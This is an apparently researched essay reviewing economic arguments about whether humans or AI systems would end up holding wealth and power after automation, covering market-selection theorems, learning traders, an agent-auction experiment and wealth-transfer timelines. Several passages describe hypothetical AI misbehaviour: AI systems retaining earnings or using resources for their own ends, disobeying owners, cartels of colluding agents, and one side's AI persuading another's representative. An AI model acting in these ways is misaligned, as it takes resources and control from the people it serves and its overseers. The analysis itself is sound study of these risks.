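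The point about wages is weaker than it seems. A reply under the post notes that the same reasoning would imply that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue down to their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than their costs for years and reinvest the difference. If AI systems earned 60% of GDP in wages, as American workers do now, and saved just 2% of those wages, they would save 1.2% of GDP every year.

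An owner can let an AI trade without supervision and still own the profits. So even if competition forces owners to stop supervising their AI systems, as Mowshowitz expects, that pressure gives them no reason to transfer their profits to the AIs.

The post argues that, unless AI is misaligned, power would end up concentrated among a few people rather than lost by everyone. The top AI companies and the American and Chinese governments have only dozens of leaders between them, who could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen and negotiate with each other. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

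A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and let their AI take over afterwards. If some leaders did this to get ahead, others would have to follow or lose their position. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains.

The post also presents its best case against its own view, a scenario in which AI systems don't seek power but use over 99% of the resources they handle for purposes of their own. People deploy them anyway, because those who refuse fall even further behind. The post argues that this probably couldn't last, since people could set millions of AI researchers to fixing the problem.

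### Capital after labour

If people keep their property, its distribution will matter much more than it does today. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains why, using hammers as an example. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and workers become more valuable. This effect has kept capital's share of income between about 20% and 40% in developed countries. Robots that need no workers stay useful as they multiply, so capital's share can rise towards 100%. Restrepo (2025) similarly finds that labour's share of GDP falls to zero once computers can do all valuable work, while wages approach the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker.

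Incomes would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from zero, where everyone has the same amount, to one, where a single person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares and the poorest half own 1%. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which are not used to make chips or robots.

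Which owners keep the wealth also depends on the type of capital they hold. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which every machine needs instructions from either a person or an AI. Once AI can give all the instructions, its owners can copy it onto every available machine, so instructions stop being scarce. After a possible early boom, the share of income going to AI software falls to zero, and the owners of chips, robots and other physical capital receive nearly everything. A trading program that anyone could copy would likewise earn its owner little, however well it forecast, though one that a single fund kept secret could still be valuable.

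Growiec and colleagues also consider what happens if AI systems own some of the capital. For incomes within a country, they treat this the same as foreign ownership, because in both cases the profits go to owners outside the country's human population. If the AI part of the economy grows faster than the human part, people's share of capital shrinks towards zero, even if their own capital keeps growing and AI systems respect every human property right.

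Owners can also fall behind when the economy comes to depend on things they don't own. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) accepts that people might begin with all the capital, but doubts that they could live off it indefinitely in a competitive AI economy. It compares them to the feudal aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, whose land mattered less once new fortunes came from factories.

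An index fund would only partly solve this problem. If each year new companies that ordinary investors can't buy come to make up 5% of all capital, an investor who owns a slice of everything else loses half their share in about 14 years. But the aristocrats lost ground to industrialists, who were also people, so the comparison shows that today's owners could lose their position without showing that AI systems would gain it. One argument that they would, from a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, is that AI systems would know more than people about which new kinds of capital were valuable. That knowledge helps the AI systems only if they can buy the capital for themselves.

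Several proposals would spread ownership more widely. Growiec and colleagues favour giving everyone an unsellable share of the income from capital, or taxing capital to fund a basic income for everyone. Trammell and Patel prefer a progressive tax on capital, but warn that owners could move their investments abroad. If capital earns 5% a year, an investor who puts all new investment into a low-tax country will hold twice as much there as in a high-tax country after about a decade. If it earns 100% a year, this takes one year.

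### The same AI for everyone

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the argument that if everyone had an equally good AI adviser, everyone would earn the same return, so wealth shares would stay roughly as they were when AI took over.

*If all invested dollars are managed by agents* starts from the same assumption but reaches a different outcome. Everyone tells the same AI to earn the highest possible return. At first there are thousands of good projects. Even a superintelligent agent can't be sure which will succeed, so some agents get lucky. They use their gains to enter markets the others can't afford, such as advanced chipmaking. Human companies tend to become less efficient as they grow, but an AI company can copy its managers, so the leader keeps expanding. Eventually, a single conglomerate owns everything worth owning, and the people whose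 agents were lucky at the start hold most of its shares.

Luck alone can make equally skilled investors very unequal in wealth. Suppose many people start with the same wealth, and each person's agent puts everything into one project at a time. The projects have the same expected return and an annual volatility of 30%, and they succeed or fail independently. The luckiest 1% own about 20% of the wealth after 25 years and about 75% after 100 years.

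Diversification removes most of this effect. If each agent spreads its money evenly over 100 such projects, the volatility falls to 3%, and the luckiest 1% own only about 2% of the wealth after 100 years.

Diversified investors would keep roughly the share of wealth they started with, because the big winners among undiversified investors would mostly have gained at the expense of other undiversified investors. After 100 years, a typical diversified investor would have about 96% of the average wealth, and a typical undiversified one would have about 1%. The post argues that agents that spread their money probably won't earn the fastest returns, which is true if they are compared with the luckiest undiversified investors. Trammell and Patel add that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by the Kelly rule eventually own nearly everything.

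The scenario also works only if the agents bet on different things, but according to the post itself, smart agents are likely to reach similar conclusions. If they all chose the same projects, they would succeed or fail together, and wealth shares wouldn't change.

Diversification helps less if large fortunes earn higher returns than small ones. If the leading conglomerate earns 12% a year and everyone else earns 10%, its wealth relative to theirs doubles about every 40 years. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) predicts that AI will favour large pools of money in this way, because when everybody can analyse the same information, the main obstacle to profiting from it is a lack of capital.

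But if anyone could buy the conglomerate's shares, their price would rise to reflect its prospects. Existing shareholders would get a windfall, and later buyers would earn an ordinary return. Lasting divergence therefore depends on the fastest-growing companies staying closed to most investors. That is plausible, since private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in Trammell and Patel's figures. They attribute the rise to the growing value of technology and other intangible assets, which outsiders find hard to assess.

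Trammell and Patel list four conditions for inequality to stabilise after full automation: everyone must face the same tax rate, suffer no shocks to their wealth, save at the same rate and earn the same return. Giving everyone the same AI helps equalise returns, but it doesn't make rich and poor people save the same fraction of their income. A commenter on the conglomerate scenario worries that large gaps in wealth would become gaps in power, because the biggest owners could influence laws, charge monopoly prices or use force. Small shareholders might lose what they had, even if their shares were once worth a lot.

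### A model in which superintelligence is useless

These arguments assume that people benefit from what AI produces. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, describe an economy in which people don't benefit. People and AI systems buy goods and services from each other or produce them for themselves, which counts as buying from themselves. Each trader spends a fixed fraction of its money with each seller, and a dollar spent with a given seller always brings the same benefit. The total amount of money never changes. Traders care only about their average benefit over an unlimited future.

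Take two traders, A and B. A gets a benefit of *a* from each dollar it spends on itself and *b* from each dollar it spends on B. If A spends a fraction *p* of its money on B, and B spends a fraction *q* of its money on A, then A ends up with *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money. Its long-run benefit in each period is

*q*/(*p* + *q*) × [*p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *a*].

Suppose B spends everything on A. If A also spends everything on B, it holds half the money and gets *b*/2. If A spends nothing on B, it ends up with all the money and gets *a*. So buying from B is worthwhile for A only if *b* is at least twice *a*.

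This can prevent trade that would help both sides. Suppose each trader gets 1 from a dollar spent on itself and 1.5 from a dollar spent on the other. They start with half the money each, so each gets 0.75 if they trade fully and 0.5 if they don't. But either could do better by keeping its money while the other kept spending. No trade is the only equilibrium, meaning the only situation in which neither trader gains by changing its own behaviour alone.

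The superintelligence result involves two people and two AI systems. Every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI system than from either person, so the AI systems never buy from people, and money that people spend on AI never comes back to them. If people spent 1% of their money on AI each period, they would lose half of it every 69 periods. In equilibrium, people buy only from each other or themselves, and the AI systems bring them no benefit.

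As in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, the result depends on AI systems keeping what they earn instead of passing it on to human owners. Cai and colleagues leave three cases for future work: one party controls several agents, the money supply grows, or traders care more about the near future. For example, someone who needs a medicine today will probably buy it even if the payment will never return to the human economy.

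The fixed benefit per dollar also matters a lot, because in most markets people who had lost all their AI customers could cut their prices. If they charged 90% less, a dollar would buy ten times as much from them, and AI systems might start buying again.

The model shows that people could keep an economy going among themselves, and that nobody in that economy would gain in the long run by buying from AI. It doesn't show that people would live well, because it also has an equilibrium in which nobody trades. The model has no land or energy for AI systems to buy up. It also fixes the amount of money, which prevents the AI economy from outgrowing the human one as it does in Growiec and colleagues' model.

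### A loyal AI for each person

If AI systems serve their owners, giving everyone an AI that represents their interests might protect people. Kulveit (2025) thinks in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that this would help but wouldn't be enough, because companies, states and other organisations also pursue goals and compete. These organisations would presumably get AI representatives too, and could afford better ones.

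Someone who sues a large company today may face better lawyers, but those lawyers are human and can be outsmarted. If the person had a cheap AI and the company had the most powerful one, Kulveit would expect the person to lose. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* quotes a commenter who imagines GPT-4 representing a citizen while the government runs tens of thousands of copies of a newer model. The commenter expects the government to talk the citizen's representative into whatever it wants.

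Organisations could also gain more from coordination. A company now works through many people, who misunderstand each other and disagree. Its AI systems could share information and work towards the same goals, while people's representatives would have different ones. Kulveit concludes that people would also need a state that tries to empower its citizens.

There is little evidence on how badly the weaker side would do. In Anthropic's marketplace experiment, people with the weaker model got worse prices but were far from losing everything. Larger gaps in ability could have larger effects. Kulveit's research group tried to study bargaining between AI systems of different strength, but cut almost all of the work for lack of funding.

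A defender of the ownership view could reply that companies belong to people, so a company's AI would enrich its shareholders. In a comment under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit argues that such an AI would serve the organisation rather than the people nominally in charge of it. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has little say in how it does so or what happens to the money. Another commenter objects that Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The post's author also asks why the people in charge wouldn't notice the problem and change the AI's goals.

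### What each side would have to show

People who expect human owners to keep the wealth have to show that property rights would survive when owners no longer contribute any work. *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* points out that property is often an entry in a database and depends on a state willing to enforce it. People who lose their savings today can go back to work, but those who came to live entirely on investments would not have that option. The essay also questions the assumptions that AI systems would own nothing and that people's preferences would stay their own, since a much more capable AI might change what people want as easily as parents change what a small child wants.

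According to the essay, an argument that rests on ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, has only a 0.6% chance of holding. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent and supposes that any wrong one would overturn the conclusion. But if a government seized everyone's investments, for instance, the wealth might still be under human control.

People who expect AI systems to end up with the wealth have to explain how the systems would get it from owners who want to keep it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentrated power leads to permanent disempowerment only if the available ways of correcting it fail. Owners of a trading system can replace it, and governments can tax its profits. If these remedies fail because the AI disobeys, the danger comes from misalignment, and the AI could be dangerous even if it forecast no better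 than people. If the AI obeys, owners would have to want something enough to give up their power to stop it, such as a higher return than their rivals earn.

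## Which kinds of learner survive in competition

The traders in the basic rain market never change their beliefs, but real forecasters learn. Two traders who both eventually learn the right beliefs can lose different amounts of money while learning. Which one survives depends on how fast each learns and which possibilities each considered at the start.

### The cost of an extra parameter

A Bayesian trader starts with a set of models, gives each a weight, and revises the weights by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Blume and Easley showed that, all else equal, complete markets favour Bayesians whose models include the true one. Among those, markets favour the ones with fewer parameters to estimate.

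An example from Massari's 2014 draft *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!* carries over to the rain market. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6 every day, whatever the weather was the day before. A simple learner knows that one day's weather doesn't affect the next, so it estimates a single chance of rain. A flexible learner estimates one chance for days after rain and another for days after dry weather. Both start by treating every possible value as equally likely and end up forecasting 60%.

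Yet the flexible learner's share of wealth shrinks toward zero. If the two learners start with equal wealth and rain follows exactly 60% of rainy days and 60% of dry days, the simple learner is about four times as rich as the flexible one after 100 days and about 40 times as rich after 10,000.

The gap comes from estimation errors that shrink but never disappear. After 100 days, the simple learner's estimate is typically off by about five percentage points, and after 10,000 days by about half a point. Relative entropy depends on the square of the error, so on day *t* the simple learner expects to lose about 1/(2*t*), in log wealth, to someone who knows the true chance. These losses add up to about ½ log *t*, which grows very slowly but has no limit. The flexible learner has to divide the same evidence between two estimates, and each of them costs ½ log *t*. In general, a learner with *d*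 parameters loses about

(*d*/2) × log *t*.

The difference between one parameter and two is therefore ½ log *t*, so the ratio of the two learners' wealth grows with the square root of time.

Blume and Easley point out that this gap disappears in the average loss per day, because log *t* divided by *t* goes to zero. The survival index uses such an average, so the two learners have the same index even though only one of them survives.

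A trader loses much more wealth by leaving out a parameter that matters than by including an unnecessary one, which causes only a slow loss. Suppose the chance of rain were really 0.7 after a rainy day and 0.45 after a dry one. It would still rain on 60% of days, so the simple learner would keep forecasting 60%. Once both learners had learned what they could, the simple learner's wealth would shrink exponentially relative to the flexible learner's, by about 3% each day.

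Good learners can also lose to lucky traders who learn nothing. Massari's *Market selection in large economies* (2019), the published version of the draft, studies a market with infinitely many traders, where some trader with a fixed opinion is always close to the truth by chance. Depending on attitudes to risk, lucky traders with incorrect beliefs can then beat skilled ones, although prices still become accurate.

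### Regret and survival

Many trading algorithms are not Bayesian. Computer scientists often study algorithms that make no assumptions about what produces the outcomes, and judge them by their regret, the gap between an algorithm's total growth in log wealth and that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round goes to zero for any sequence of outcomes.

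*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) puts both kinds of learner in the same market. This market works like the basic rain one, except that there can be more than two outcomes and traders reinvest all their wealth each round.

Regret translates directly into wealth in this market. Over 100 days with 60 rainy ones, the best fixed strategy in hindsight puts 60% on rain. Trader A from the earlier example did exactly that and had no regret. Trader B put 50% on rain and had a regret of about 2.0, which is the logarithm of A's 7.5-to-1 lead. For any two traders *n* and *m* who start with equal wealth,

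log(wealth of *n* / wealth of *m*) = regret of *m* − regret of *n*.

Both traders' regret uses the same benchmark, so the benchmark cancels out. The equation holds after any number of rounds, however the traders make their decisions. A trader therefore survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every rival's, no matter how small its regret is compared with the number of rounds.

Even a trader who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the observed frequencies differ slightly from those probabilities by chance. Easley and colleagues calculate that this trader's expected regret approaches (number of outcomes − 1)/2, which is one half in the rain market. Because this regret stays bounded, a rival whose regret keeps growing will vanish.

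The best no-regret algorithms for this problem guarantee that regret grows no faster than log *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. This is excellent by the usual standard of computer science. The simple learner is one of these algorithms, since a Bayesian who starts by treating all probabilities as equally likely invests exactly as the standard exponential weights algorithm does.

The simple learner's share of the money shrinks toward zero when it competes with a Bayesian that considers only ten values for the chance of rain, including the true value of 0.6, and gives each a tenth of the weight. The Bayesian in effect splits its money equally among ten funds that each bet on one value forever. The fund betting on 0.6 does as well as a trader who knows the true chance, so the Bayesian always has at least a tenth as much money as that trader. The simple learner has no such guarantee, because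 it spreads its initial weight over infinitely many values. If it rains on 60% of days, the simple learner has about an eighth as much money as the informed trader after 100 days and about an eightieth after 10,000.

In one of the paper's simulations, one outcome has a 0.7 chance of occurring, and two Bayesians both include the correct model among those they consider. The first considers three models and starts with a third of its weight on the correct one, while the second considers four and starts with a quarter. Both survive, and the difference in starting weight gives them long-run wealth shares of about 57% and 43%. In another simulation, a Bayesian drives out a trader that considers the same three models but uses UCB, a no-regret method that tries each option and increasingly favours those that might be best.

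These results depend on gains compounding. Easley and colleagues note that in auctions or retail pricing, a slower learner may keep earning a profit each period without facing extinction, unless its past profits determine how much it can do in the next period.

### How a good Bayesian can fail

The ten-value Bayesian wins because its list includes the truth. Suppose another Bayesian considers only 0.5 and 0.7. It settles on 0.5, as the earlier market did when two traders held these beliefs, although an even mix of the two would be exactly right. From then on it loses the same amount every day on average. Easley and colleagues prove that a Bayesian without the truth on its list vanishes against any no-regret learner, however small the Bayesian's error.

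A trader whose probabilities are slightly wrong can stay ahead of a learner for years. If the trader bets on a 50% chance of rain from the start, the simple learner typically catches up after about 105 days. If the trader bets on 58%, it takes about 4,900 days, or 13 years. Easley and colleagues derive upper limits on how long such a trader can expect to hold more than half the wealth. If ε is the error in the trader's probabilities, the limit is proportional to 1/ε² against a rival with constant regret, 1/ε³ against one with logarithmic regret, and 1/ε⁴ against one whose regret grows with the square root of time.

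They also simulated this contest for a million rounds, with a true probability of 0.7. The Bayesian's closest model was 0.8, while the UCB learner had 0.7 among its options. The Bayesian held at least half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 rounds. In the second half of the simulation, the UCB learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time. The simulation illustrates the theorem, but it isn't a fair test of the two methods, since only the UCB learner had the true probability available.

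Learning more slowly can help a trader whose models are all wrong. Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, compares a Bayesian with a trader who has the same information but responds to it less strongly than Bayes' rule requires. The under-reacting trader never loses all its wealth to the Bayesian, whatever the outcomes. It can take all the Bayesian's wealth if some combination of models is more accurate than any single one and the under-reaction is strong enough. For example, if the true chance of an event is 0.6, models that put it at 0.5 and 0.7 meet the first condition, but models that put it at 0.3 and 0.5 don't, because no mixture of those two is more accurate than 0.5 alone.

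A Bayesian with the right model on its list can also fail if it makes small errors in updating. Easley and colleagues consider a trader who tosses a coin each round to decide whether to give past evidence slightly too much weight and new evidence slightly too little, or the reverse. The errors average zero, but old evidence still loses weight over time. With 10% errors, one overweighting and one underweighting together multiply its weight by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so after 1,000 rounds it typically has less than 1% of its original weight. The trader's beliefs never settle, and it loses to any learner that converges to the truth.

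The theorem covers errors of any size, but very small ones may not matter in practice. With errors of 1%, evidence takes about 92,000 rounds to fade that far, so a run of unusual weather would rarely mislead the trader.

Changes in the world are more dangerous for a Bayesian. Easley and colleagues use an example with two models, both of which the Bayesian considers. In weather terms, suppose the wet model gives a 75% chance of rain each day and the dry model gives 25%. The wet model is correct for 200 days, then the climate changes and the dry model is correct. By day 200, the Bayesian has typically seen 100 more rainy days than dry ones. Each rainy day triples the odds it gives the wet model and each dry day divides them by three, so odds that started even are now 3¹⁰⁰ to one. The drier climate takes about 200 days to bring them back to even, which is as long as the Bayesian spent learning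 the old climate.

If the weather matches the true odds, the Bayesian is about 115 billion times as rich after 200 days as a trader who learns nothing and always puts the chance of rain at 50%. After 300 days, the Bayesian is about 13 million times poorer than that trader.

A Bayesian whose models allowed for a change in climate would have adapted sooner, but it would have had more to learn. Some no-regret algorithms also handle changes well, but their regret grows even when nothing changes, so in a stable world they lose to an ordinary Bayesian with the right model.

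### Two hybrid methods

Easley and colleagues propose two ways to combine the speed of a Bayesian with more protection against mistakes.

The first adds 1/*t*² to every model's weight after the update in round *t*, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The added amount shrinks quickly but keeps every weight large enough for the model to recover. In the example of the changing climate, the dry model would still have a weight of about 1 in 40,000 on day 200, instead of 1 in 3¹⁰⁰. The trader would typically come to favour it after about three weeks of the new climate instead of 200 days. With high probability, regret stays constant if nothing changes and grows logarithmically if conditions change a fixed number of times. The method works only if the new conditions match a model on the list.

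The other method protects against an incomplete list. The trader follows the Bayesian strategy while simulating a no-regret algorithm on the same outcomes. If the Bayesian strategy falls too far behind the simulation, the trader switches permanently to the no-regret algorithm. The allowed gap grows slightly faster than the square root of time, so that a trader with the right model has at most a 1/*T* chance of switching by mistake over *T* rounds.

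This rule is extremely cautious. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.6, and a Bayesian that considers only 0.5 and 0.7 plans to trade for a million days. By the paper's formula, it would switch only after roughly 290,000 days, when it would already have lost practically everything to a well-informed rival. A smaller threshold would save more of its money but cause more false alarms. The method meets its guarantee about average regret, but in a market the switch can come too late to protect the learner's wealth.

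### What this suggests about AI traders

These theorems concern idealised learners, not language models, and assume that each trader is too small to move prices, so applying them to AI traders is an inference. It suggests that an AI system could forecast better than people on average and still lose its wealth to them when the world changes. The Bayesian in the changing climate had learned probabilities that were right for most of the 300 days, but it was ruined over the last 100 because it was so confident in them.

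An AI system can score well on a test that averages accuracy over many questions and still risk losing most of its wealth, because returns compound and one bad period can wipe out years of gains. For example, a system trained on data from calm markets might do very well until a crisis, then bet heavily on patterns that no longer hold.

The inference doesn't favour people over AI in general. People also cling to old beliefs, and a company can retrain its AI system or test many strategies in parallel, which both hybrid methods depend on. An AI trader that was more accurate than people and also noticed changes sooner would have a much better chance of surviving than one that was only more accurate.

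### Agents that bid for the right to act

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied selection among actual AI agents. The agents in each experiment used the same language model with fixed parameters and differed only in their written instructions, which told each agent when to offer its services and what to do if chosen.

At each step of a task, the agents that considered themselves suitable entered an auction, and the highest bidder acted. It paid its bid to the previous agent, and the last agent to act received the reward for the task. Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5, a verifier bids 8, and the reward is 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 5, the executor pays 5 and receives 8, and the verifier pays 8 and receives 10. All three make a profit, including those that only did preparatory work for later agents. If the verifier's work earns no reward, the verifier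 loses the 8 it bid.

Agents kept their earnings from one task to the next and paid a regular rent. The system removed bankrupt agents and created new ones by varying the instructions of rich agents or correcting the instructions of failed ones.

Most agents could do only part of a task. In mathematics, each could write only a short passage, and in financial research, each could use only one of four tools. The table compares the trained economies with the best alternative on each task.

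| Task | Agent economy | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B model | 57.0% | 51.9% (single unrestricted agent) |
| Mathematics, Gemma-2-9B model | 45.1% | 44.3% (single unrestricted agent) |
| Financial research | 60.0% | 50.0% (debating agents; self-improving agents) |
| Scientific research, average | 8.5% | 1.8% (self-improving agents) |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 (single unrestricted agent) |
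| Cloud data transfer, best cost (lower is better) | 657 | 930 (evolutionary coding agent) |

The agents improved greatly with training. The Llama economy began at 15.9% in mathematics and the financial one at 45.0%. But some of the advantages over other methods are weak. The 57.0% in mathematics comes from the best run, and the average was 43.9%, below the single agent's score. The financial test had only 20 questions, so a lead of ten percentage points is a difference of two questions.

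Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the economy to see how much each one mattered. The full system averaged 52.5% on the financial tasks, compared with 48.0% without auctions, 33.5% without copying successful agents, and 26.0% without correcting failed ones. Creating new agents thus contributed more than the auctions did.

Another test included a generalist that could use all four financial tools. Its numbers rose briefly, then fell back to one, while some types of specialist grew to between five and eight agents. Having more tools didn't let the generalist take over, but it used the same language model as its rivals, so it was no more intelligent than they were.

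Wealth tracked usefulness in this economy because its designers wrote the rules for that purpose:

- An outside measure of success determined the rewards, so agents couldn't profit just by persuading each other that their work was good.
- Payments to the previous agent rewarded useful early steps.
- Rent eliminated agents that did nothing.
- Each newcomer bid slightly more than its highest rival in the first auction it could enter, so the system tried every newcomer that found a suitable task.
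- Bids then stayed fixed, so an agent that had bid more than its work was worth went bankrupt instead of lowering its bid.

Qi and colleagues prove that, under such rules, the highest bid among lasting agents comes close to the value of the best available specialist. The proof assumes that the same situations keep recurring with the same average payoffs and that good newcomers keep arriving, so it does not cover the kind of change that ruined the Bayesian.

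The rules don't prevent collusion either. Payments between members of a cartel cancel out, so a cartel can survive as long as it doesn't lose money to outsiders overall, and it may become a monopoly.

The experiment also kept wealth separate from control over each task. Bids were fixed, so a rich agent couldn't use its savings to outbid a poor one. Wealth only protected an agent from bankruptcy and made the system more likely to copy it.

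## How fast wealth moves to better forecasters

The theorems about market selection concern an unlimited future, so how much they matter for AI depends on how soon the wealth would move. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) says that the theory of efficient markets skips to the end of the selection process, when well-developed strategies no longer earn much, and expresses doubt that real markets get there quickly. *Market force, ecology and evolution* gives a rough estimate of "years to decades", based on how fast investors typically move capital between strategies.

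### Mistakes about economic growth

Hongjun Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) studies an economy in which some investors know the average growth rate and others are wrong about it. Yan ranks investors by a survival index that combines the accuracy of their beliefs, their patience and their risk aversion. This index counts disadvantages, whereas Blume and Easley's counts advantages, so the investor with the lowest index wins. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones eventually lose everything. But with realistic numbers in the model, Yan found that selection was "excessively slow".

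A formula from the 2003 model by Kogan and colleagues helps explain why. If two investors have log utility and one of them is wrong about the growth rate, the log of the ratio of their wealth changes each year by an average of

½ × (error / volatility)².

Suppose the economy's growth has a volatility of 18% a year, as in their examples, and the mistaken investor is off by one percentage point. The formula gives about 0.0015 a year. At that rate, the investor's share of wealth would take about 710 years to fall from a half to a quarter. The pessimist in their example, who was off by 13 points, would lose the same share in about four years. Because the formula squares the error, an error 13 times smaller makes the loss take about 170 times as long.

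Greater risk aversion slows the shift further. If both investors have a risk aversion of 5 and can choose how much to save, the log of their consumption ratio changes only a fifth as fast, so the worse forecaster's share of consumption takes about 3,600 years to fall from a half to a quarter.

The result depends heavily on volatility, because higher volatility both slows selection and makes mistakes harder to detect. If growth varied by only 3% a year, the investor with log utility who was off by one point would fall from half the wealth to a quarter in about 20 years. But a mistake of that size would also be much harder to make, because nine years of data would be enough to estimate average growth with a standard error of one point. With a volatility of 18%, that takes 324 years.

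Yan also found that if investors' preferences differ even slightly, one whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can take over the market. In the example above, an investor who spends 4.8% of their wealth each year instead of 5% gains about 0.0021 a year in log wealth, more than the 0.0015 lost through the one-point mistake. In an economy growing by 2% a year, a risk aversion of 1 instead of 1.1 would have a similar effect. In *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*, Muraviev (2011) studied investors who also learn and care how their consumption compares with other people's, and concluded that the market selection hypothesis still largely holds.

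Reversals caused by small differences in preferences are slow too. The mistaken investor who spends 4.8% would need about 16,000 years to go from 1% of the wealth to 99%. Neither investor would gain much on the other over any period that people plan for.

Wealth can move faster when investors trade many assets, because better-informed investors can add up gains from betting against separate mistakes about each one. *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) models investors who misjudge the expected returns of many assets. In its calibration, an investor whose estimates are off by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years, or roughly 11% a year. Earlier studies with a single asset had found much smaller losses.

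### From 1% to 99% of the wealth

We can use the rain market to calculate how long a takeover would take. Suppose an AI agent starts with 1% of the wealth and we want to know when it will have 99%. The ratio of its wealth to everyone else's has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19.

If the true chance of rain is 0.6 and everyone else believes it is 0.5, the log of the ratio rises by an average of 0.020 per round, so the agent needs about 460 rounds (9.19 divided by 0.020). If the true chance is 0.51, the log rises by an average of only 0.0002 per round, and the agent needs about 46,000 rounds. The table assumes that everyone else always believes 0.5 and that a year has 250 trading days.

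| True chance | Bets needed | Time at one bet a day | Time at 100 bets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 460 | 1.8 years | 5 trading days |
| 0.55 | 1,800 | 7.3 years | 18 trading days |
| 0.51 | 46,000 | 184 years | 1.8 years |
| 0.501 | 4.6 million | 18,400 years | 184 years |

When a trader's forecasting edge is one tenth as large, wealth takes 100 times as long to move to that trader. Market size doesn't affect this time because, as Easley and colleagues note, only the traders' relative wealth matters.

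The calculation makes the strong assumptions that every bet is independent, that everyone puts all their wealth at stake in every round, and that the agent's rivals never learn. The last column also assumes that the bets come one after another. An agent with a 51% chance of winning at even odds should stake 2% of its wealth on each bet, so placing 100 bets at once would take twice as much money as it has, and it would have to borrow the rest.

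The same method works for any steady advantage. If an agent's wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, it needs about 920 years to go from 1% to 99% of all wealth. With a ten-point advantage, it needs a little under a century. An agent that forecast no better than people but spent 1% of its wealth a year while they spent 4% would need about 300 years, if nobody had other income. That is slower than the 184 years for an agent that makes one 51% bet a day, but the agent doesn't have to find anything the market has missed.

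### How luck compares with skill

The times in the table are averages, and luck can change them a great deal. In the first case, the log of the wealth ratio rises by an average of about 2.0 over 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 2.0, so luck matters about as much as skill at that point. With a true chance of 0.51, the same average rise takes 10,000 rounds, or 40 years at one bet per trading day.

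After 46,000 rounds, the agent in the second case has only an even chance of having reached 99% of the wealth, and about a 14% chance of still having less than half. For a 95% chance of holding 99%, it would need about 97,000 rounds, or nearly 390 years of daily bets.

Over shorter periods, luck can easily make some unskilled traders richer than a skilled one. Suppose 1,000 traders each stake 2% of their wealth at even odds every trading day, choosing sides at random. Another trader stakes the same percentage but is right 51% of the time. If they all bet on different events, on average about 240 of the random traders would be richer than the skilled one after ten years.

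Outside money can speed up selection only to a limited extent. A trader with a good record can attract other people's savings and so manage far more than it has earned. But the market's wealth shares change in the same way as a statistician's confidence. The 46,000 bets that take the agent from 1% of the wealth to 99% are therefore also what a statistician would typically need to go from 1% confidence in its skill to 99%. Investors who moved their money sooner would often be backing traders who had merely been lucky. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium* adds that marketing and psychological appeal affect which strategies attract money.

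An AI agent might be easier to evaluate than a human trader, since its developer could test it on thousands of past or simulated events before it traded. Evidence of its skill would build up faster than its profits. Past events are an imperfect test, though, because the agent may have learned the outcomes from its training data, and a strategy that worked in the past may no longer work.

### Why 100 trades are rarely 100 bets

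Trading thousands of times a day doesn't give a program thousands of independent bets. If it estimates that a share is underpriced and buys it in 1,000 small orders, it has made one bet. Trading more often also doesn't help an investor whose only advantage is a better estimate of long-run growth, because the gain in the formula above depends on the number of years that pass, not the number of trades.

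Bets on different companies overlap as well, because the same news about interest rates or a recession moves many share prices at once. Suppose an agent makes 100 equally good bets each day and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. Together they are worth

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 9.2

independent bets. The agent with a 51% chance of winning would then need about 20 years to go from 1% to 99% of the wealth, instead of under two. Making 10,000 such bets a day would hardly help, because with this correlation they can never be worth more than ten independent ones. The agent would need either to hedge the risk that the bets share or to find questions that have less to do with each other.

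Some of the most important forecasts also take a long time to prove right. An agent may know better than anyone which energy technology will be cheapest in 30 years, but it can't collect on the final outcome until then. It can profit earlier only if new evidence persuades other traders and the price moves towards its forecast. It can bet on many such questions at once, but money tied up in one bet isn't available for another.

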